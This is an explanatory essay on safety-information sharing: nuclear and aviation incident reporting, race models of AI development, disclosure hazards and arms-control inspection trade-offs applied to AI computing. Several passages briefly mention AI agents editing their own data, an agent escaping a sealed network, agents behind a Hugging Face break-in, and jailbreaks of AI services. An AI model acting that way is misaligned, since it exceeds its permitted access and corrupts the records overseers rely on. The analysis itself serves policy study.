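On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Pressure fell, but an instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

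The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had both investigated the earlier incident. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also recognised the danger. But nobody told the utilities that ran such reactors what their operators should do.

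On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators again trusted the rising water level, and cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency supply running. A notice would have addressed their exact mistake, but it might not have been enough, because the commission also criticised their training and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident.

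The two plants had the same supplier and regulator, which both knew about the problem, so commercial rivalry does not explain this failure. No one was responsible for turning an engineer's concern into an instruction and sending it to every plant.

### The flaw in Chernobyl's control rods

The Soviet state owned all of its reactors, yet information about a known flaw in them did not reach the people who needed it. The RBMK reactors at Chernobyl had control rods that absorbed neutrons to slow the chain reaction. Most rods also had a graphite section below the absorbing part. According to a translated test record at Forgotten Chernobyl, the core was 7 metres high and the graphite 4.5 metres long. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with about 1.25 metres of water below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod started down and the graphite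 pushed this water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber could slow it. When nearly all the rods were raised, an emergency shutdown could therefore briefly increase the power.

According to the test record, engineers had measured the effect as small increases during checks of single rods at Chernobyl's units 3 and 4. The checks at unit 4 must have taken place before the accident that destroyed it. In other tests, engineers dropped all the rods together, including some already partly inserted, and found no increase, which may have made the problem seem less urgent. After tests in 1983, the designers told other RBMK plants that they intended to limit how many rods could be fully raised, but they never imposed the limit.

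The operators had a rule to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that ended in the accident, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was meant to help them control the distribution of power in the core. The reactor's documents did not mention that below this limit the shutdown system could raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it. Dyatlov went to prison for the accident and had reason to blame the designers, but World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* also states that nobody had told the operators about the danger. It adds that they had broken procedures. On 26 April 1986 they let the figure fall well below 15 rods, then started an emergency shutdown, and the reactor exploded.

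In August 1986, a Soviet delegation explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign experts in Vienna. Its leader, Valery Legasov, told reporters that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its first report on the Soviet account, according to Nuclear Engineering International. After more information emerged, the group issued an update, IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), which put more of the blame on the design. The Soviet Union had the most to hide, and it had chosen what to share in 1986.

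### Peer reviews that stay confidential

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends around two weeks at a plant. The team watches operators at work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and reports to the plant's management. INPO grades each plant and discusses the grades privately with the utilities' chief executives. A poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of peers and can raise the plant's insurance premiums. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to all its members, which nobody did after Davis-Besse. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in Moscow in 1989, organises similar reviews around the world.

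The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) keep their plant reviews confidential because staff are more candid with visiting colleagues when lawyers, journalists and campaigners will not read the result. In 1992 a US appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold from the public reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The NRC may read INPO's findings, but the public cannot judge whether the reviews are rigorous or whether plants act on them. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a WANO member when the plant melted down in 2011.

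Peer pressure also has limits, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it had much more force after the regulator acted. INPO privately criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the utility's board for change, and the company's leaders soon left.

### What Boeing did not disclose

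Aviation had all of these arrangements by 2018, but they did not prevent two crashes of Boeing's new 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. In March 2019 a false reading triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

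Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The two had concealed that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training short, because that made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. Pooled data from routine flights could hardly make up for the concealment, since MCAS stayed inactive on most of them.

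The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and regained control by switching off the motor that was moving the tail. Their written report left out this step and the most serious warning they had received, so the next crew did not know about either. Boeing told airlines about MCAS within two weeks of the crash. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, although its own analysis suggested there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a repair. FAA (2021) reports that expert reviews have since identified a need for better oversight of aircraft certification.

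### How far the same conditions hold for AI

Airlines share accident reports partly because a crash frightens every airline's passengers, and airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals. A serious AI accident could also bring public anger and new laws down on all developers. But some developers sell their products as safer than others, so news of a failure can move customers from one developer to another. An AI failure also tends to reveal more to competitors. A rival airline learns nothing about how to run its business from a report that a pilot misread a chart, whereas OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in revealed how capable its unreleased model was.

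Protecting people who report mistakes would be easier to copy. The OpenAI staff who let a test continue after the June alert would probably speak more freely to an investigator who could not pass their statements to a court. As in aviation, the protection could exclude deliberate violations and leave victims free to sue. Investigators of AI incidents would also need records that the system under investigation cannot alter, because some of OpenAI's agents, unlike flight recorders, edited their own data.

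Anonymity is much harder to protect among frontier AI developers. ASIAS can hide one airline among 45, many of which fly the same aircraft, but there are only a few frontier developers, and their models and tests differ. If five of them pooled reports, each would know that any report it had not written came from one of the other four, and a few technical details might reveal which one. A third party could share advice without describing the incident behind it, for example by telling every developer to check a certain kind of network connection. The developers would then have less evidence for judging whether the advice applied to them.

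NASA and MITRE also have an independence that AI investigators mostly lack. Neither needs an airline's invitation to stay in business, whereas METR could see and publish only what OpenAI allowed. INPO shows that an industry's own body can also do useful work, and AI developers have their own sharing scheme. But INPO is backed by a regulator that can close a plant. California's AI law requires some reports but does not require developers to license their models, so a company that ignored its peers would risk less than a nuclear utility does. The authorities had the information after Davis-Besse, and again before the Potomac collision, but did not act on it either time. An AI regulator would therefore need not only the right to receive reports but also a duty to warn other developers and follow up.

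The largest difference between these industries and AI may be the military value of the information. A confusing approach chart is of little use to an enemy, so rival states can exchange crash reports. The Army's absence from ASIAS suggests that even in aviation, sharing is weaker where armed forces are involved. Governments have occasionally offered each other safety devices even for nuclear weapons, but a lock for a warhead does not help anyone build a warhead. A detailed report on how an AI agent escaped from a sealed network could help another state attack such a network.

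## How disclosure can give away capability or speed up a race

Sharing safety information can cause harm even when the information is accurate and the sender means well. A rival or a criminal may use it to build a stronger system or get past a safeguard. It may also show competitors how far ahead or behind they are, which can tempt them to cut back on safety to win. Leaving out technical details reduces the first risk, but what remains may still reveal who is ahead.

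### How rivals and attackers can use safety information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts the risks of true information partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a known fact that dangerous people might have overlooked.

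Test results can create an idea hazard by showing that an ability is attainable. Suppose a company could spend $100 million on training a model to find software flaws, and success would bring in $250 million. If the company puts the chance of success at 30%, its expected return is $75 million, which is less than the cost, so it will not start. A rival's announcement that its model has passed a test of this ability might raise the company's estimate to 60% and the expected return to $150 million. The company would then have a reason to go ahead, even though it had learned nothing about how the rival did it.

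Vulnerability reports show attackers where a safeguard fails. Even a notice that omits the prompts, like CERT/CC's on the two jailbreaks, reveals that such prompts exist and work on many services. A developer can fix a model that runs on its own servers before publishing the details, but it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a published attack may work on those copies for as long as anyone uses them.

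Safety techniques can also make a model more useful, so disclosing them can give away capability. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, for example, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a safety technique that also improves performance. The same is true of *elicitation*, the methods testers use to get a model to do its best on a dangerous task. Without good elicitation, a tester may miss an ability that a criminal would find. But one such method, telling a model to "think step by step", also improved results on many ordinary tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

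Disclosing training details gives rivals methods to copy, which can make a race closer. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can keep up with the leader. The leader may then be unable to pause. Suppose it needs six months to design and test controls after the rest of its system works. With a one-year lead it can do this and stay ahead, but with a two-month lead it would fall four months behind. A small lead may also lead it to reject a safeguard that makes its system slower.

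Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques is good as long as it does not reveal too much else. Openness about a developer's goals and governance is generally welcome because it may build trust. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but may intensify the race. Publishing code and scientific methods does the least harm early on, because they would probably have spread anyway before the final stage. Bostrom adds that outside help may benefit safety more than capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do.

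It is hard to tell when the early stage has ended. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) examines the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes several tiers of release and allows more openness only after a rigorous risk assessment.

### Research that rivals can share more safely

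Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks when rival states cooperate on AI safety research. The work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, or it might help the rival more than one's own country. It might also expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden entry point in shared software.

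Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research for these risks, and judge verification methods and written standards of good practice less risky than shared infrastructure and tests of AI models. Verification usually confirms a claim that somebody has already made. A method for checking how much computing power a training run used, for instance, does not make anyone's model more capable. Written standards, which could include a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all parties already know.

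Sharing infrastructure is riskier because the computers and software used for safety research can also help build stronger models, and because a partner might tamper with the shared systems. Sharing tests of dangerous abilities may reveal how to draw those abilities out of a model and, in fields such as weapons, secrets unrelated to AI. A state that wants such an ability could also use the tests to measure its progress.

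Designing a check on computer chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and a rival that helps design it might build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such checks openly and paying people to find flaws in them. States could more safely work together to test models for false or biased answers, or share the software that runs tests without sharing the tests themselves.

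This comparison covers only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits. The safest information to share may also be the least useful. A shared definition of an incident reveals almost nothing, but Anthropic would not have learned from it that its test environment was connected to the internet.

### What happens when rivals know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how knowledge of a rival's progress affects safety. Each team has a capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

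A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two such teams and µ = 2, full safety sets each team back one point, which is half the whole range of capability.

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowered its safety by a small amount *d* would raise its chance of winning by *d*/2, a gain worth about *d*/2. But it would also add a disaster risk of *d* in the half of cases it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *d*/2. It gains nothing overall, so both teams keep full safety and there is no disaster.

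If each team knows its own capability but not the other's, each sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8, and a team with 0.4 chooses only 0.2, since it has little chance of winning without taking risks. The more capable team still wins, so a disaster is most likely when both teams are weak. The average risk of disaster over all possible pairs is 33%.

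If both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.6 and its rival 1.5. The rival could score 1.5 by dropping all precautions, so the leader must cut its safety level to 0.1 to match that, which brings a 90% risk of disaster. If the rival's capability is only 0.4, the leader can take every precaution and still win with a score of 0.6. Had the leader known only its own capability, it would have run a 20% risk in both cases, so public information removes the risk when the rival is far behind and greatly increases it when the rival is close. Over all possible pairs of capabilities, the average risk with public information is 42%.

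The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (µ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In this model, learning one's own capability always increases the danger. Learning the rival's as well increases it further only if µ is above a threshold. For two teams, that threshold is 1 when *e* = 1 and 5/3 when *e* = 0.5. For any *e* up to about 0.62, it is ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*).

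The threshold exists because the two dangerous situations become rarer at different rates as µ grows. When capabilities are public, risk arises when two teams are within a given distance of each other, and doubling µ makes this roughly half as likely. When each team knows only its own capability, risk arises when both fall below a given level, and doubling µ makes this a quarter as likely.

The number of teams can affect the risk more than what the teams know. With five teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% in either of the other cases.

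Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about their own capability, because nobody could tell how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test their AI systems, so the useful comparison for them is between private and public knowledge of capability. The model also leaves out agreements between teams. Each team makes only one decision, and the team with the highest score always wins.

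There is some evidence that people behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind both contributed to unsafe choices. But the experimenters varied only the maximum risk, so the results do not show whether people would have been more careful if they had known less about their opponents.

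### Races that luck can decide

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race that the weaker performer can still win. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. At a decisiveness of 1, a team that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning, and at 6 it has a 65% chance.

In the worked example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. In less decisive races, close rivals gain less by cutting safety, and a team that knows it is far behind does not cut safety in the hope that its opponent is weak. As in the earlier model, a race in which no team knows any capabilities, even its own, is always at least as safe as one in which each team knows only its own.

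Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures. In 1939–1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they were spending far more money on speed. This fits Bostrom's view that openness does less harm at an early stage. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that danger increases when safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own care. AI may be such a case, since several developers release powerful models.

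### Sharing ways to be safe

These race models vary what teams know about capability. Sharing knowledge of how to be safe has a different effect, because it changes how much performance teams lose by taking precautions. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, halving that loss is equivalent to doubling µ. For two teams with *e* = 1, µ = 2 and public capabilities, this would cut the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%. Sharing a safety technique could therefore help even in a race where sharing information about the leader's capability increases the risk.

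Making a technology safer can also encourage people to use more dangerous versions of it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) calls this risk compensation. Suppose a state chooses a cautious version of an AI weapon with a 5% risk of disaster over a powerful version with a 30% risk. A rival then shares research that lowers the powerful version's risk to 15%. If the state switches to it, the risk it takes triples from 5% to 15%. If the research had lowered the powerful version's risk to 3%, switching would have reduced the risk.

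Bitter enemies may already be using the powerful version, in which case lowering its risk from 30% to 15% immediately halves the danger. Sharing safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high, although states are then least willing to share anything. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small improvements until they add up to a large one.

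Their model also gives a different result for close races, because states can wait and learn how to use a technology more safely. Two equals may both hold back in the hope of winning later, while a capable state that has fallen behind a bitter enemy may gamble. News that a rival has caught up could therefore be reassuring, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it would be alarming. The effect of such news depends on whether a competitor that waits has a realistic chance of winning safely.

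A leading state can also offer knowledge in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Under some conditions both sides do better by keeping the pact than by breaking it, so they need no outside enforcer.

These results don't count against a developer showing a rival that it is careful. In the assurance game described earlier, such evidence makes restraint worthwhile for the rival, and the developer can sometimes provide it without revealing how capable its best model is.

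### How much secrecy protects

Much safety information is already public or easy to reproduce. A competitor with a similar model can run its own tests, and an attacker can try jailbreaks without reading a notice about them. If one company's model passes a hacking test, others will probably guess that theirs may soon pass it too.

But reproducing a result takes time, and a company may not know which of many possible tests is worth running. Disclosure can point it to the right one, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The same information helps honest developers, because a warning saves them from searching everywhere. Sharing a fact that every rival could find in an afternoon would be harmless, but it would not make anyone much safer.

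A stronger objection to secrecy is that rivals may overestimate the threat. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had only 4, but it kept building rapidly and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure of the real Soviet numbers might have prevented this race.

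Accurate information can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, it proved that it was ahead of the United States in a close race. President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority but now sped it up, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. The missile case also involved a false public boast, so it supports checking claims more than making more of them.

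If developers reveal their position only when they are far from their rivals, their silence will suggest that the race is close. To hide this, a developer needs a fixed rule about what it discloses, whatever its results. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing itself encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

Developers and governments can also call information sensitive because it is embarrassing. A more honest Soviet account of Chernobyl, for example, would have taught competitors nothing dangerous. When someone wants to withhold a fact, an independent reviewer could ask who might misuse it and how.

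Embarrassment can still be a good reason for confidentiality. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* cites a study of the US central bank, where members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall after the bank began publishing detailed transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. As with INPO's plant reviews, this is a reason to limit who hears about a mistake, but not to hide it from everyone.

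### One test disclosed in four ways

Suppose developer A tests whether its model can break into computer systems. The test has 100 tasks, and a safety protocol requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50. A's model solves 62. Developer B's model solves 40 tasks on B's own, equally hard test. B doesn't know A's score and considers every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, so it estimates a 59% chance that A is ahead. The table shows what happens as A discloses more. The numbers are invented.

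| A discloses | What this adds to safety | What B gains as a rival |
|---|---|---|
| "Threshold crossed" | Others know that such models now exist and can prepare for them | B learns that A leads by at least 10 tasks |
| The score and basic test conditions | Others can judge how far the model is over the threshold | B learns that A leads by 22 tasks and, if A reports regularly, how fast A is improving |
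| The method, including tools, number of attempts and elicitation | B tests its model again, finds that it solves 58 tasks and adds safeguards | B can get 18 more tasks out of its own model and learns that A leads by only 4 |
| The full test set and records of the model's work | Others can repeat the test exactly and find errors in it | B gets 62 worked examples of break-ins and 100 tasks to train on |

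If A announces that it has crossed the threshold, it reveals no method, but B then knows who is ahead. B learns more about the race from the exact score, but not much more about what to do, because it still believes its own model is safely below the threshold.

The method is much more useful to B. Without it, B might release a model that can do more damage than anyone at B realises. But the technique that reveals the hidden ability also makes B's model more capable, and B learns from the corrected score that the race is close. A trusted third party could avoid part of this problem by telling B to test again with more attempts and better tools, without passing on A's best technique. If B's model then solved 52 tasks, B would know that it needed safeguards but would not have learned how to solve the other six.

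Once B has the method, publishing the full test set would add little to B's immediate safety. It would also help criminals, and B could train its model on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. A later score of 90 might then reflect only memorized answers. The full set is most useful to someone who doubts A's result, such as an auditor, and A can show it to them without publishing it.

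## Why a state that obeys a rule may still refuse inspection

A state that keeps its promises can still have a good reason to keep inspectors out. Showing secret material to an inspector is safer than publishing it, but the inspector may work for a rival or pass on what they see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the *transparency–security trade-off*, because access that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses or secrets. In their theory, a deal to limit arms must give the rival a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it, without revealing anything that would tempt the rival to attack or start an arms race. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

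### When a deal needs no inspectors

Coe and Vaynman model two states. B can try to arm in secret, and A can respond with war, sanctions or more arms of its own. They can avoid these costs through a deal in which B does not arm and A gives it better terms in their other disputes. If B admits no inspectors, A has to rely on outside monitoring. A deal of this kind is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

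- δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.
- λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning how much more the two states get in total from the deal than they would get if it collapsed.
- k is what one period of trying to arm costs B.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed.
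- V is what B could expect if the deal collapsed before it had armed.

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating for one period. The left side is the most A can threaten to take away. B loses its reward if A catches it, and also if it succeeds, because a newly armed state has a strong incentive to show its weapons and demand better terms.

Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 1, k = 0.05 and W − V = 2.5. The gain from cheating is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.40. The left side is 0.9(0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.18 + 0.72τ. A deal is therefore possible if τ, A's chance of detecting cheating in each period, is at least 0.22/0.72, or about 31%. If B could arm faster, with λ at 0.3, the minimum would rise to about 56%.

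### How exposure can rule out a deal

If outside monitoring is too weak, B can admit inspectors. The inequality above must still hold, with a higher τ and with S and V adjusted for what A could do to an exposed B. Coe and Vaynman add a condition for B's security:

1 + δE − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here E is what A could expect from a conflict with B after inspecting it. V keeps its original value because this condition applies after B has expelled the inspectors. The right side is the total value of lasting peace, if each period of peace is worth 1. That value must outweigh A's temptation to strike while B is exposed and B's temptation to expel the inspectors and arm openly.

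In the example, lasting peace is worth 10. Suppose a conflict would be worth 8 to A and 1 to B, or 3.5 to B if B had armed. These values give the same S and W − V as before. The security condition becomes 2.3 + 0.9E ≤ 10, so inspections can raise the worth of a conflict to A from 8 to at most 8.56.

Suppose A has only a 10% chance of detecting cheating without inspectors. Inspections raise that chance, but they also improve A's outcome in a conflict at B's expense. The table applies both conditions to three invented cases.

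| Value shifted to A for each extra 10 points of detection | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 37% | 66% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 51% | 38% | No |

In the last case, no level of inspection works, although both states would be better off with a deal. Exposure lowers the level of inspection B can allow and raises the level A needs. A has to get more from the deal to be kept from striking, which leaves less to reward B for complying.

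Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempted B was to cheat, as long as A could react quickly enough. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why states fail to agree. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, and find that a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal that limits both.

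### Saddam Hussein's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed the inspectors anyway. After the United States invaded in 2003, it turned out that Iraq had no such weapons.

Outside monitoring could not have settled the matter. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and afterwards it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq could hide such programmes, so the lack of direct evidence did little to reassure them.

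Giving inspectors more access would have put Saddam in danger. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the refusals as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

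Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspections is better than the evidence that war would have been avoided, but both claims are open to dispute. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that further revelations made sanctions unlikely to end, but that continued denial also kept them in place. If so, Iraq's leaders would have had a reason to withhold information even if no inspector had been a spy. They also had trouble controlling their own subordinates.

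Historians also disagree about what the United States wanted. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into those who stress the threat from weapons and terrorists and those who think the United States aimed to preserve and extend its dominance. If the second group is right, perfect inspections might not have stopped the invasion.

A trusted third party that reported only whether Iraq was complying could in principle have avoided the trade-off. The UN inspectors were supposed to be something like that, but a third party is useful only if the inspected state believes that its enemies have not infiltrated the third party.

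### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the great powers' largest warships. Neither provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it long before it was finished. They could not measure a ship's exact tonnage, but the British Admiralty considered small violations unimportant and wrote that "large excess would be readily detected".

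The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. A government would have needed inspectors to check such limits. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that intrusive inspection could work, and British and French officials accepted that it had worked.

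Britain did not want inspectors at home, although it had no secret build-up to hide. Its stocks of some war material had run dangerously low, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", and the Admiralty believed that safety depended on keeping this secret. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack, and France might have stopped relying on that promise if it had seen how low the stocks were. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

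The naval treaties limited competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan ended them. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the negotiation records for a rival explanation of the pattern, that governments limited only offensive weapons. Governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to call its own weapons defensive.

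The contrast between ships and aircraft is better evidence for the theory than Iraq is. The same governments negotiated over both in the same period, so their general distrust of one another cannot explain why they limited only one. Internal documents also show officials worrying about exposure when they had no need to persuade a foreign audience. This evidence establishes that the trade-off was real and influenced decisions. But a handful of cases cannot establish how often it prevents a deal, and officials who dislike a limit for other reasons may find it convenient to object to the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

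### Where AI computing and AI software fit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In its account, the amount of monitoring a deal needs depends on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. How much an inspector might learn by accident depends on how deeply armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. The paper applies this framework to 24 military technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed category over time.

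| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that rely on outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Of the five cases they place there, only biotechnology has a treaty, and that treaty lacks proper verification.

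AI software belongs in the dead zone. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket could also plan them for an army, and its code and weights may not show which it is doing. An inspector would have to examine the model closely to find out, and might learn a lot about other products and weapons that use it. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to defeat attempts to control military AI. But their forecast goes beyond their data, because the 24 technologies they studied are all weapons or weapon platforms, and they deliberately left out technologies that only improve other arms.

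Outsiders may be able to check some limits on AI computing. They can find a large data centre, much as they once found shipyards, because it is full of specialised chips and draws a great deal of power. But they cannot tell from outside what the chips are doing, and the same cluster may train a commercial model one week and analyse intelligence the next. A limit on the number of chips at a known site would therefore resemble a limit on battleships and be easier to check than a limit on what the chips compute, which would be closer to a limit on aircraft factories.

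A narrower rule might work better. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that general AI arms control is unlikely to succeed, but they are more hopeful about a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which should make it stand out, and nothing in the economy would depend on a system that did not yet exist. States could also keep these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see less. Katzke and Futerman warn that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing for it. Frontier developers also train their largest models to sell them, so a rule would have to separate a forbidden project from the next commercial product, and the two might look the same until late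 in training.

Governments could make checking easier by banning more. In the 1920s they could have avoided the problem of civilian factories by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost cars and lorries too. Similarly, a ban on all large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on only the dangerous ones, but it would cost the economy more.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could instead limit what they do with AI. If a state used AI to shut down a power station, others could see the outage without inspecting a model. But the state that was attacked could respond only after the damage, and it may not know whom to blame. Hugging Face saw the effects of the July 2026 break-in for days without knowing whose agents had caused them.

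### When better sensors are also better spies

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argues that improved monitoring technology can make agreements easier or harder to reach, depending on who controls what it collects. Satellites take pictures from outside a state's territory whether or not there is a treaty, so using those pictures to check compliance exposes nothing new. Small, cheap satellites should therefore make agreements more likely. Drones that fly over another state's territory with its permission may have the opposite effect, because they can change course or record more than they should.

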